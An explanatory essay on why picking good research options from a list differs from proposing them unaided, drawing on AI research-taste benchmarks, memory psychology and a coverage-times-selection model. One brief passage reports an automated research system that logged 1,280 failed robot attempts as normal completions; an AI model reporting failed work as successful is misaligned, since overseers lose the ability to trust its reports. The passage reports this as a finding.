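# The gap between selecting good research options and generating them unaided

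## Choosing among research options and proposing them

Research taste is good judgement about which problems, directions and experiments are worth pursuing. Writers define its scope differently. *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), a note by the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah, limits it to the ability to choose good problems. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds what to read and which methods to try, and *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) applies the term to single experiments, whose worth a researcher has to judge before seeing the outcome. Research taste includes both picking the best of several options that somebody else has written down and thinking of a good option unaided, and a person or a machine may be able to do one without the other.

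The difference between choosing and proposing research matters because researchers use tests of choice to judge how near AI is to running research alone. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had language models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals, because people may need to automate safety research if AI development outpaces the work on its risks. A model running that research would not be given a list of proposals to choose from. Kanke cites a risk assessment by METR, which evaluates AI models, that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents (models that act through tools over many steps) to set research agendas. If models choose much better than they propose, a good score on choosing overstates how close they are to running research alone.

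### One decision, with a list and without

A decision point is a moment in a research project when someone has to choose the next step and no rule settles the choice. Suppose a team trains a language model on a new set of worked mathematics problems, and the model's score on a mathematics test falls from 44% to 31% for reasons nobody knows. Such moments are common. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws on recorded sessions in which the company's researchers tried to find out why a training run kept crashing or why a model did badly on a benchmark. These moments are also ambiguous. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), a negative result may come from a flawed method or a faulty evaluation, or it may be an interesting finding in its own right.

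An evaluator could put the case to a model with four next steps attached:

- A. Train again at a lower learning rate, so that each training step changes the model less.
- B. Run the old model through the current test code and check that it still scores 44%.
- C. Add more worked problems and train for longer.
- D. Drop the new problems and retrain on the earlier set.

The evaluator could instead give the model the same logs without any options and ask what to do next. Option B takes little effort and could rule out a whole class of explanations. A model that had assumed the test code was correct might never propose option B, even though it would see its value on reading it.

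The list gives the model more than the wording of B. It implies that at least one good step exists, since an item with no best answer would be useless to the evaluator. It lets the model compare B with three alternatives instead of estimating how much B is worth. It also shows when a decision is needed. In a real project, the 31% might sit in a table among forty other numbers, and someone would have to notice it and stop to decide what to do next.

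A list can also contain accidental clues to its answer. B is the only one of the four options that involves no retraining, so a model could pick it because it stands out. Such clues are common in ordinary multiple-choice tests. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes classifiers that reached high accuracy on popular datasets when given the answer choices without the question. A discriminative shortcut is a way of picking the right item from a list without being able to produce it.

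The version with the list is a forced-choice probe, a test in which a model reads a research situation and picks from a fixed list of options. A to D are supplied options, which the evaluator wrote or took from a source other than the tested model. The option the evaluator considers best, here B, is the reference option, and the other three are distractors. Selection accuracy is the share of items on which the model picks the reference option. A free proposal is what the model writes on the blank page.

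In published probes, the reference option is seldom as clear-cut as B. One item in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) concerns a project that trains agents to search biomedical papers and answer questions from them. The model reads the project's goal and its results so far, then chooses between two directions. One is to give the agents tools that working scientists use, such as following citations and checking the reliability of a source. The other is to let human experts approve or redirect the agents' decisions. The project's own researchers recommended the tools, so that is the reference option. The distractor is a direction that the researchers behind a similar paper recommended for their own project, so it is hardly a bad idea. Trehan and Chopra do not treat the reference option as objectively correct.

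To remove shortcuts, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reword all the directions into one style and check that each distractor was plausible and distinct. Each distractor also had to be within 25% of the length of the authors' direction. Each model then saw every pair in both orders, and its choice counted as correct only if it picked the authors' direction both times. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time under this rule, compared with 50% for a single choice between two, so a selection accuracy is hard to interpret without the guessing rate.

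Some tests are framed as decision points but aren't real ones. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a research decision as a recurring commitment that can be posed as a question about the state of a project, takes an answer of a fixed type, and has a defensible right answer. It lists 24 types, including whether a result is anomalous, which action to take next, and when to stop. In the paper's benchmark, a program assigns the right answers by explicit rules, so a high score shows that a model's answers match those rules. No such rule determines what to do about the 31%.

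### The tasks between the list and the blank page

Tasks differ in how much help the evaluator gives. From most help to least, they are choosing between two options, choosing among many, rating one option alone, proposing an option from a hint, proposing one freely, and noticing that a decision is needed.

A longer list of options makes choosing harder, and not only because a lucky guess becomes less likely. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families between 5 and 160 candidate answers on tasks such as medical diagnosis. Accuracy fell as the list grew. Longer prompts explain little of this, because adding up to 7,520 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text changed accuracy by at most 8.5 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correct answer's score fell while the wrong answers' scores stayed roughly level.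 Splitting 160 candidates into small groups and having the same model choose in stages raised its accuracy by about 20 points, so part of the difficulty was comparing many options at once. None of these tasks involved research decisions. A longer list of research options also reveals less about what a good option would be, and a list of every conceivable next step would help hardly more than no list at all.

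Baig and colleagues also ran what they call a tougher setup, in which the model scores one proposal at a time and the preference between two proposals follows from their scores. The model is still given each proposal's content, but without another to compare it against, so it must use its own standard for a good proposal.

A model tested with hints isn't shown even the content of an option at first. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turns 30 neuroscience papers into maps of which subtopics a project has to explore before others. The model writes its next move in its own words. A program converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepts the move if it is close enough to a step that the map allows at that stage. If it isn't, the model gets a hint. Each step has four hints, each closer in meaning to the intended move. The last one names the move outright,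 which turns the free proposal into a supplied option with no distractors.

Fully free proposals start only from the research situation. Kanke asked six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for five small experiments each. The models received a recent paper on language processing and its code, but no summary, suggested gap or direction. They then ranked their five experiments, which is a selection task among options they had generated themselves. Zhong and colleagues asked for whole research proposals based on the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026), in *Where Research Ideation Begins*, set both selection and generation tasks. Models either picked from a list of candidates the shortcoming of a paper that later work took up, or read the paper alone and wrote down three shortcomings themselves.

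A free proposal can't be checked against an answer key, so its score depends on how a match is defined. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026), a judge compares the model's next step with the researchers' and gives up to two points each for the part of the project it acts on, what it does to that part, and the concrete settings. The judge in *Priced Guidance* (2026) is more lenient. It checks whether the proposal addresses the same specific problem as a real paper and shares the advance that sets that paper apart, and separately whether the idea makes as much sense as the paper's on its own merits. It doesn't penalize a different mechanism. The choice of scheme can decide the result. Suppose the team with the 31% score checked its test code, while a model proposed reading fifty of the wrong answers. The model's step might have exposed the same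 fault just as quickly, but it would score next to nothing under the stricter scheme. A low score for free proposals can therefore mean that the ideas are poor or merely different. A forced-choice probe avoids this ambiguity by leaving the merely different ideas out of its options.

Even when a model proposes its own next step, somebody else has usually chosen the moment for it to do so. Anthropic showed Claude models the record of a research session up to the point where the human researcher took a detour, and asked what they would do next. The models had no options to choose from, but the evaluators had used hindsight to find that point. Anthropic treats the results as relevant to whether a model could eventually run its own investigation, where nobody would point out such moments.

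Noticing is the hardest of these abilities to test, because almost any question reveals what there is to notice. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) hid logic puzzles in invented letters, receipts and logbooks, and gave them to 25 models with and without the question stated. Stating the question raised most models' scores by 9 to 37 percentage points, but it made no difference to Grok-4.6, and GPT-6 Sol scored 14 points higher without it. Even the version without the question began by telling the model to determine what the record required it to figure out, which strongly hinted that there was something to find. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) gave no such hint. Its tasks came from business and professional life, and each appeared at first to call for an analysis that was wrong. The best of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.6, recognised the real problem in 27.9% of the tasks, although the models could explain the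 relevant concept when asked.

*Agon* (2026) describes a robot-control program that never touched its target object in 1,280 attempts, while the automated research system running the experiment logged every attempt as a normal completion. Cui planted false results in the simulated neuroscience projects and found that 2025 models such as o3 and GPT-5 were weak at spotting them. Many did about as well as chance when asked directly whether a result was valid. The share they caught could be even lower in the middle of a project, when nothing prompted them to check.

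This order ranks the tasks by how much help they include, and GPT-6 Sol's result suggests that difficulty need not follow it in every model. Raw scores can mislead here too. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, the same evidence with progressively less help. The evidence was records of experiments on artificial networks of 20 genes, and the models had to identify the hidden fault that had upset the network. They were right in 88 to 100% of cases when given two candidate causes and the measurements that each cause predicted, in 51 to 74% when given the two causes without the predictions, and in 37 to 77% when given neither.

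Scores with and without the list of causes have different chance levels, so they don't show that the list was worth little once the predictions were removed. A guess between two named causes is right half the time, whereas the setup allows more than forty possible faults. The weakest model's 51% with the list is therefore barely better than guessing, while its 37% without the list is far above chance. When the models also had to run the experiments, they diagnosed 9 to 58% of the same networks.

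### Judgement capability and ideation capability

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, state the two ends of this range as formulas. They begin with the impact of a paper p, which they measure in citations. Let cₜ(p) be the number of new citations that p receives in year t after publication. Its impact is the sum of the expected numbers over all years:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

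E is the expected value, the average over what might happen. In practice, the sum has to stop after a finite number of years.

Judgement capability concerns pairs of papers, a and b, from the same field and period. The correct label y(a, b) is 1 if I(a) is greater than I(b), and 0 otherwise. A model θ reads both papers and gives its own label, Judge(a, b). Its judgement capability is

JudgeCap(θ) = E[ 1{Judge(a, b) = y(a, b)} ]

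where the term in braces counts 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they do not, and the average runs over all the pairs. This is selection accuracy on a two-option probe, with the more cited paper as the reference option.

For ideation capability, a model φ receives a single seed paper s and writes a new research idea, Thinker(s). The measure is the expected impact of that idea, averaged over seed papers:

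ThinkerCap(φ) = E[ I(Thinker(s)) ]

Neither formula contains the other, so a model can have one capability without the other. A model that ranked every pair of papers correctly but proposed only trivial variations on the seed papers would have a JudgeCap of 1 and a poor ThinkerCap. One that wrote excellent follow-up ideas but chose between finished papers at random would have a high ThinkerCap and a poor JudgeCap. Tong and colleagues say a model has strong scientific taste only when both are high, and they trained separate models for the two tasks.

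The two quantities are also on different scales. JudgeCap is a share between 0 and 1, where random guessing scores 0.5, while ThinkerCap is a number of citations with no upper limit, so subtracting one from the other does not measure the gap between them. Tong and colleagues also did not observe ThinkerCap directly, because nobody has carried out or cited the proposed ideas. They compared idea generators by showing three other language models two ideas at a time and asking which had the higher potential impact, so their evidence about proposing ideas also comes from forced choices.

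## Recognition, recall and overlooked options in people

People can often pick out an item from a list that they could not have produced on their own. Psychologists have studied this difference most closely in memory. In a recall test, people reproduce what they learned, either unaided or with a cue such as a related word. In a recognition test, they see the item and say whether they have seen it before, or pick it out from new ones. A forced-choice probe resembles a recognition test, and a free proposal is closer to recall.

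People usually score much higher on recognition than on recall. Harry Bahrick and colleagues (1975) tested 392 people on the names and faces of their high-school classmates, between three months and nearly fifty years after they had left school. For the first 15 years or so, people picked about 90% of the names and faces correctly from sets of five. They produced far fewer names when they had to write them down without a list. Many of the names they left out must still have been in memory, since people could identify them on sight.

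### Searching memory and checking the result

Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, an introductory text, divides remembering into encoding (learning something), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (getting at it when needed). When recall and recognition tests follow the same study session, a difference between their scores has to arise at retrieval.

People recall common words such as "house" better than rare ones such as "gourd", but they recognise the rare words better. This is evidence against one possible explanation of the gap between recall and recognition, that recall needs a stronger memory. If that were the reason, anything that strengthens a memory should raise both scores.

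Walter Kintsch (1970) explained such results by dividing recall into two stages, and John Anderson and Gordon Bower (1972) worked out a detailed version. First the person searches memory, where one word brings up others linked to it. Then the person checks each candidate for a stored connection with the list. Suppose the list included "bread". The person might think of "kitchen", then "butter", then "bread", reject the first two because nothing connects them with the list, and write down the third. Recall fails if "bread" never comes to mind or if the person wrongly rejects it. In a recognition test the experimenter supplies "bread", so the person only has to check it.

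A common word has links to many others, so a search of memory is more likely to reach it. But people meet common words everywhere, so it is harder for them to tell whether "house" feels familiar because it was on the list or because they read it in yesterday's newspaper. Kintsch also found that people recalled lists of related words better than lists of unrelated ones, but did not recognise them better. Relations between the words give the search more routes to follow, but they don't help people judge whether a word was on the list.

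The team with the falling mathematics score could fail in either of these ways. If nobody thinks of re-running the old model, the search has failed, and a list of options can prevent that. A list can't prevent a failure of the check, where someone thinks of re-running the model but dismisses the idea because the test code has always worked.

The account also predicts that people can never recall a word they would fail to recognise, because recall would require them to find the word and then recognise it.

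### Words that people recall but do not recognise

Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson (1973) found that people often failed to recognise words they could later recall. Their participants studied 24 target words, each next to a weakly related word, such as "chair" next to "glue". The researchers then gave them words strongly related to the targets, such as "table", and asked them to write down whatever came to mind. The participants produced 74% of the targets. When asked to mark which of their written words had been on the list, they marked only 24% of the targets they had produced. When later shown the original neighbours, such as "glue", they recalled 63% of all the targets.

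These percentages contradict the strict prediction. The participants recognised about 18% of the targets (24% of 74%), and another 26% had never come up in the writing task. Even if they later recalled every word in both groups, that would account for only 44 of the 63 points. So they must have written, failed to recognise and then recalled at least 19% of the targets. With a word like "chair", the search had succeeded, since the participant had written it down, but the check had failed.

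Defenders of the two-stage account replied that memory stores meanings rather than words. Lynne Reder, Anderson and Robert Bjork argued in 1974 that a word's sense can change with the word beside it, so participants failed to recognise words only because they were checking for a sense they had not studied. Tulving and Michael Watkins (1977) then found the same failure with words that have a single meaning, which makes the reply harder to defend. Paul Muter (1978) also found it in general knowledge. Many people do not recognise "Cooper" as a famous author's name, but supply it when asked for the author whose first names were James Fenimore.

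Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue works to the extent that the person took it in together with the item. James Nairne has objected that this match is not enough, and that a good cue has to point to one item rather than many. "Glue" meets both conditions, because the participants had seen it with "chair" and with nothing else on the list.

Surroundings can act as cues too. Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley (1975) had divers learn lists of 36 words on land or underwater. After learning on land, the divers recalled an average of 13.5 words on land and 8.6 underwater. After learning underwater, they recalled 11.4 underwater and 8.4 on land. In a later experiment with a recognition test, the location made no difference, probably because people could see the word itself, which is a much better cue than the surroundings.

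Recognition is therefore easier than recall in most tests, but a good enough cue can make recall easier. This could happen with research options. Someone who notices that a colleague edited the test code last week may immediately think of re-running the old model. The same person might overlook that step in a list of four options if nothing in the list mentions the edit.

### Objectives that people endorse but leave out

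Memory experiments test people on material they learned for the experiment. In a real decision, people have to draw on everything they know and want, without being told what to remember. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people do this. An objective is something a person wants a decision to achieve, such as keeping down the cost of a holiday. It is a standard for judging options, not an option itself, but a person who overlooks an objective may also overlook the options that would serve it.

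Business students first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in choosing an MBA programme. They then ticked the objectives that were relevant to them on a master list of 28, which included location and the range of elective courses, and matched these with their own notes. A ticked objective without a match was one that the student considered relevant but had not thought of. A second study repeated the procedure with executive students and 31 objectives. A third used 29 objectives for choosing a summer internship, a decision the students were making at the time.

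| Study | Participants | Objectives ticked | Matched to own notes | Ticked only after seeing the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The objective counts are averages per person. In each study, people had left out a little over half of the objectives they ticked. The method slightly overstates the omissions because it doesn't count objectives in the students' notes that were missing from the master list. In the first study there were 1.8 of these per person, and counting them lowers the share left out from 56% to 49%. However, the matching was generous, which understates the omissions. For example, one student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" with making good networking contacts.

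The students often omitted objectives that they later ranked as important. In the first study, 71% had missed at least one of their five highest-ranked objectives, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. They ranked the objectives just after matching, when they could see which ones were their own and might have favoured those. In the second study, the students ranked their top ten by email about a week later, and 79% had missed at least one of their top five, while 35% had missed the most important one. The delay may explain the increase, although these executive students had also written shorter initial lists.

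Unaided lists were still better than a random sample of what people cared about. Students missed more than half of their objectives overall, so if importance had made no difference to what came to mind, more than half of the students would have missed their top objective. In the first study, students left an average of only 1.4 of their top five objectives out of their notes. People tended to think of the most important objectives first, but they stopped before they had listed all the important ones.

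Lack of effort explains little of what the students missed. If it explained more, students who wrote down the fewest items would have found the most new ones on the master list, but the correlation between the two counts was slightly positive (0.18, not statistically significant). Students in the internship study had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still missed about as much as the others.

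It is harder to rule out that the list itself persuaded people. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, and almost any sensible objective sounds relevant once somebody mentions it. A student might also have left out an objective such as enjoying the work because it seemed too obvious to write down. However, the students did not approve of everything they read. They rejected about half of each master list. In the internship study, they also rated objectives from 1 to 9 for importance. Those they had thought of themselves averaged 7.4, and those they had only recognised averaged 6.8. An invented objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, averaged 2.9. Still, the ratings cannot show whether an objective mattered to the students before they read it.

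Bond and colleagues also describe how, in 1995, Keeney began helping Seagate, a maker of disk drives, to define what its new software company should achieve. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and asked specifically about customers, shareholders, staff and society. Each executive later received a written record to correct and extend. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and the managers agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 14 of the 39 (36%), with a range of 8 to 23.

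The combined list still contained only what at least one of the 12 had thought of. Anything all 12 overlooked does not count as an omission, so 36% is a generous estimate of how complete their lists were. Any measure that compares a person's ideas with a pool of other people's is generous in the same way.

These studies do not show that the omissions led to worse decisions. Bond and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not examine which programmes or internships the students chose. A student who forgot an objective could still have picked the internship that served it best.

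In a follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested several kinds of help. People wrote more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they were given category names, or when they were challenged to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Sample objectives and a challenge without the warning helped less. A category name works much like a cue in a memory test, because it directs people's search. The warning contains no objectives, but people learn from it that they have stopped too early.

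### Actions and causes that people overlook

Psychologists call thinking up possible actions "act generation". Studies of it are more relevant here than studies of how people think up objectives, because a next step in research is an action. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* summarises several experiments in which college students worked on realistic problems and rarely came up with all the actions worth considering. In one of them, by Pliske, Gettys, Manning and Casey, substantial payments improved neither the number nor the quality of the actions. A fuller evaluation by the same four researchers, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987), used a university's shortage of parking spaces as a test problem.

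The results from the payments and from the week of reflection in the internship study both suggest that people who have run out of ideas are not holding back ones they could produce with a little more effort. But a parking problem has no agreed set of good solutions, so a low score can partly reflect disagreement with the researchers about which actions were worth considering.

People are also poor at noticing what somebody else has left off a list. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches and smaller branches, to show why a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, the engine, and mischief by other people) and a seventh for all other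 problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

Two further groups of students saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Their instructions warned that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. If these students had noticed the gaps, they would have assigned the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems". The researchers used the estimates of people who saw the full tree to calculate how large that category should then have been. They also repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

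| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the full tree attributed 7.8% of starting failures to "all other problems", and mechanics who saw it attributed 6.0%. Students whose tree had missing branches attributed 6.2 points more to that category than students with the full tree, when they should have attributed 39 points more. They spread most of the missing failures over the branches they could see, attributing 43.2% to the battery, compared with 26.4% among students with the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a tree with missing branches gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start than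 people who saw the full tree.

Slovic and colleagues explain this by availability, the tendency to judge things as likely when they come to mind easily. The missing branches did not come to mind, so people treated them as rare. Another explanation is that people trusted the tree. They could reasonably assume that a list of main causes included the most important ones, and the warning did not say that anything as common as a flat battery might be missing. In that case, the students might have named the battery if asked for causes without seeing a tree.

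The mechanics knew that ignition faults stop cars from starting. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, although the mechanics made 41% of the adjustment that was due and students who saw the same shortened tree made 16%. The size of this difference is uncertain because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one. The result agrees with *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, where people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but still did not adjust fully for missing branches.

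The fault-tree experiment is weaker evidence about unaided thinking than the studies of objectives and actions, because participants did not have to produce the missing causes. But it does show that a list can draw attention away from what is not on it. Someone choosing among four research options may overlook a better fifth, even one they would have thought of without the list. A forced-choice probe cannot detect this mistake, because it scores people only on the options it contains.

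### The same examination questions with and without answers

Examinations allow a cleaner comparison because the same question can be asked with or without a list of answers. The correct answer is also settled in advance, which it was not for the objectives or the parking problem. Amir Sam and colleagues (2019) compared the two formats with 1,417 final-year students at 20 British medical schools. The students answered questions about clinical cases, once in a few words of their own and once by choosing the best answer from a list. They scored higher with the list.

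That design compares each student with himself or herself, but seeing the same question twice could influence the second answer. Janet Mee and colleagues (2024) avoided this in a high-stakes internal medicine examination. They turned 71 multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions and randomly assigned the versions so that no candidate saw both versions of a question. The short-answer versions were generally harder, took considerably longer, and were slightly better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites this study among its reasons for not using multiple choice to test how well language models write from the viewpoint of a past period.

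Part of any such difference comes from guessing. A student who can write the correct answer to 60% of the questions would score 68% with five listed answers, because blind guesses on the rest would add 8 points even if the student recognised none of the other answers. Ruling out two of the five answers before guessing would raise the score to about 73%. Only the part of a gap that exceeds what guessing and elimination can produce is evidence that students recognise answers they cannot recall.

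The extra time may matter for research too. Choosing from a list removes most of the search, and a long search delays the work even when it succeeds. A test that records only whether the final answer is right would give the same score to a step someone saw at once and one that took them three days.

### Where research differs from remembering

In all these cases, people failed to recall something they had stored in memory. A medical student who cannot write down a diagnosis has usually met it in a lecture or a textbook, the words in a memory test were on the list, and the mechanics had repaired faulty ignitions. Some research decisions fail in the same way. A researcher who has been misled by faulty test code before knows to check it, but may not think of it when a score falls. Cues, category names and lists should help with these decisions for the same reasons they help with objectives.

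A new research direction may never have been in anyone's memory. A researcher can know two methods well and never have combined them. They cannot find the combination by searching memory, so they have to construct it from the two methods. The percentages from memory tests, and even those from the studies of objectives, therefore do not predict how often people miss new directions. The gap could well be larger when people have to construct an idea from what they recall.

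Checking a candidate is also different in research than in a memory test. In a memory test, the word either was on the list or was not, and a feeling of familiarity is useful evidence. For a research option, the person has to judge whether it would be worth the effort, and familiarity can mislead. A well-known approach may feel right because the researcher has read about it many times, while a better one may seem odd because it is new. The students who ticked objectives had an easier task than judging research options, since they knew best what mattered to them.

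In research, recognition may therefore lose its usual advantage over recall. Almost anyone in a field can list ten untried directions, and one of them may be excellent, but picking it out could take months of experiments.

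## A two-step model of unaided choice

An unaided researcher can miss a good next step by never thinking of it, or by thinking of it and choosing something else. A simple model of the decision treats these as two steps. An agent, which can be a person or a machine, proposes n options of its own. It then rates each one with some error and acts on the one it rates highest. It succeeds only if its list contains a good option and it picks a good one:

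unaided success = coverage × selection

Coverage is the probability that at least one of the agent's proposals is good. Selection is the probability that the agent picks a good option when its list contains one. Because selection is conditional on the list containing a good option, multiplying the two gives the exact probability that the agent picks a good option unaided. Using a forced-choice score as the value of selection is doubtful, because that score comes from options supplied to the agent.

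The same division appears in work on repeated sampling, which means asking a language model the same question many times and keeping one answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) separates coverage from precision, its term for the ability to identify the correct answers among the samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) expresses success as the same product of two probabilities.

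### One proposal and ten

Suppose the team whose mathematics score fell to 31% is inclined to retrain at a lower learning rate, and that this would get it nowhere. The agent thinks of one alternative, which has a 0.15 probability of being good. When it is good, the agent prefers it to retraining 80% of the time. Its unaided success is

0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12

The same agent would score 80% on a forced-choice probe that put a good step next to a bad one, 68 points above its unaided success rate of 12%. In 100 unaided decisions it would fail 88 times, 85 because it had no good idea and 3 because it rejected one. Perfect judgement would raise its success rate only to 15%.

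Making more proposals helps much more. If the agent makes ten, each with an independent 0.15 chance of being good, the probability that all ten are bad is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20. Coverage is then 0.80, and if selection stayed at 0.80, unaided success would be 0.64. But both factors are likely to be lower. Proposals from one agent tend to repeat one another, which reduces coverage. A longer list also gives the agent more bad options to pick by mistake, which reduces selection.

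If all ten proposals are the same idea in different words, coverage stays at 0.15. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyses the cases between this and full independence. It compares repeated attempts at a problem to members of one household in a survey, who resemble one another more than strangers do. Let s be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and ρ the correlation between the success of any two attempts, which is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Bay and Yearick prove that the coverage of n attempts falls below 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ whenever the attempts are correlated.

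To calculate how far it falls, they assume that the chance of success varies from problem to problem according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The probability that all n attempts fail is then

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

where α = s(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − s)(1 − ρ)/ρ. For ten proposals with s = 0.15, this gives:

| Correlation between proposals (ρ) | Coverage |
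|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 15% |

Language models do repeat themselves when they propose research, and extra proposals then add little, as a later section reports.

Attempts can be correlated in this sense even if the agent never repeats itself, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose each proposal has a 0.30 chance of being good in half of all decisions and no chance in the other half. The average is still 0.15, but ten independent proposals now give only 49% coverage, since more proposals don't help with the second half. In a real case from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts would give 96% coverage if every problem were equally hard, but the measured success rates for individual problems give 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

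### Choosing from longer lists

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, describes how the length of a list affects selection. In its simplest form, each option gives the agent an impression of quality. The impressions of bad options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Those of good options vary by the same amount around a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), so a larger d′ means that the agent can tell good from bad more reliably. The agent picks the option with the strongest impression. With m options, one of them good, it is right when the good option makes a stronger impression than all the others:

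P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ dx

The integral runs over all values of x. Here φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability that a value drawn from that distribution is below x. Adding bad options doesn't change d′, but makes it more likely that one of them will look excellent by chance.

| Number of options | Guessing | Ability d′ = 1 | Ability d′ = 1.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
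| 2 | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 69% |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 61% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 45% |

Under this theory, an agent that scores 76% on pairs is therefore as able as one that scores 38.5% on lists of eight, and a score of 55% on lists of four indicates more ability than a score of 70% on pairs. Raw scores from tests with different numbers of options cannot be compared until they are converted.

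Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d’ for M-alternative forced choice*, published a table for doing so. Smith (1982), in *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, fitted a formula to it that needs only a pocket calculator:

d′ ≈ [0.86 − 0.085 ln(m − 1)] × ln[(m − 1)P/(1 − P)]

P is the share of correct choices and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 76% on pairs gives 0.99, and 38.5% on lists of eight gives 1.03. The quality of a research option, unlike the loudness of a tone, has no physical unit. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* (Bradley and Massof, 2019) extended the theory to such qualities and tried it on face perception tasks with visually impaired people.

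The agent in the example scores 80% on pairs, so its d′ is 1.19. With ten independent proposals plus retraining, it has to choose among eleven options, and more than one may be good. Iyengar derives a formula for an agent that submits the top-rated candidate from a mix of good and bad ones. Counting retraining as another bad option, the formula gives an unaided success rate of 44% rather than 64%. Coverage is still 0.80, but selection drops from 0.80 to 0.55.

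The conversion depends on the wrong options being about equally tempting, and in real tests they often are not. *The effect of the number of distractors* (2021), an analysis of multiple-choice exam questions, found that students' share of correct answers fell from 90% with one wrong option to 81% with seven, while the theory predicts a fall to about 65%. Exam writers may run out of plausible wrong answers, and a student who knows the answer can ignore any number of them. Strong language models can also be hard to distract. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026), Gemini-3-Pro-preview and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored over 99% with 4 options and lost 1.0 and 1.4 points with 100.

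Converting a score on pairs to a score on longer lists also depends on the assumption that good and bad options vary by the same amount. *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions* includes an example in which an ideal observer is right 74% of the time with two options and 58% with four. Under the equal-variance assumption, 74% on pairs would mean about 52% on lists of four. Comparing scores on lists of the same length and kind is safer than converting them. An agent is also likely to mistake its own bad proposals for good ones more often than it would the weak distractors in an exam, because it thought each proposal worth writing down.

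### Whether finding or recognising is the bottleneck

Under some selection rules, the success rate levels off however many proposals the agent makes. Suppose the agent accepts 80% of good options and 20% of bad ones, then picks at random from those it accepted. With one proposal, it succeeds 12% of the time, as before. With ten, Iyengar's formula for this rule gives 40%, and the rate never exceeds 41% because 59% of the options the agent accepts are bad. Coverage still rises towards 100% as the agent makes more proposals.

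Brown and colleagues observed this pattern when they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct up to 10,000 attempts at each MATH problem. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then chose a final answer by majority vote or with reward models, which are trained to score answers. The best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports the same plateau on geometry problems. In its blinded audit, only a small fraction of the selected correct answers came with a defensible derivation, so coverage may overstate how many problems a model can solve with sound reasoning.

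*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a general reason for such plateaus. More samples make a useful action more likely to appear, but they give the judge no new information about which action is useful. That information has to come from elsewhere, such as running the code, checking a proof or asking a reviewer who knows the subject. In research, it often has to come from an experiment.

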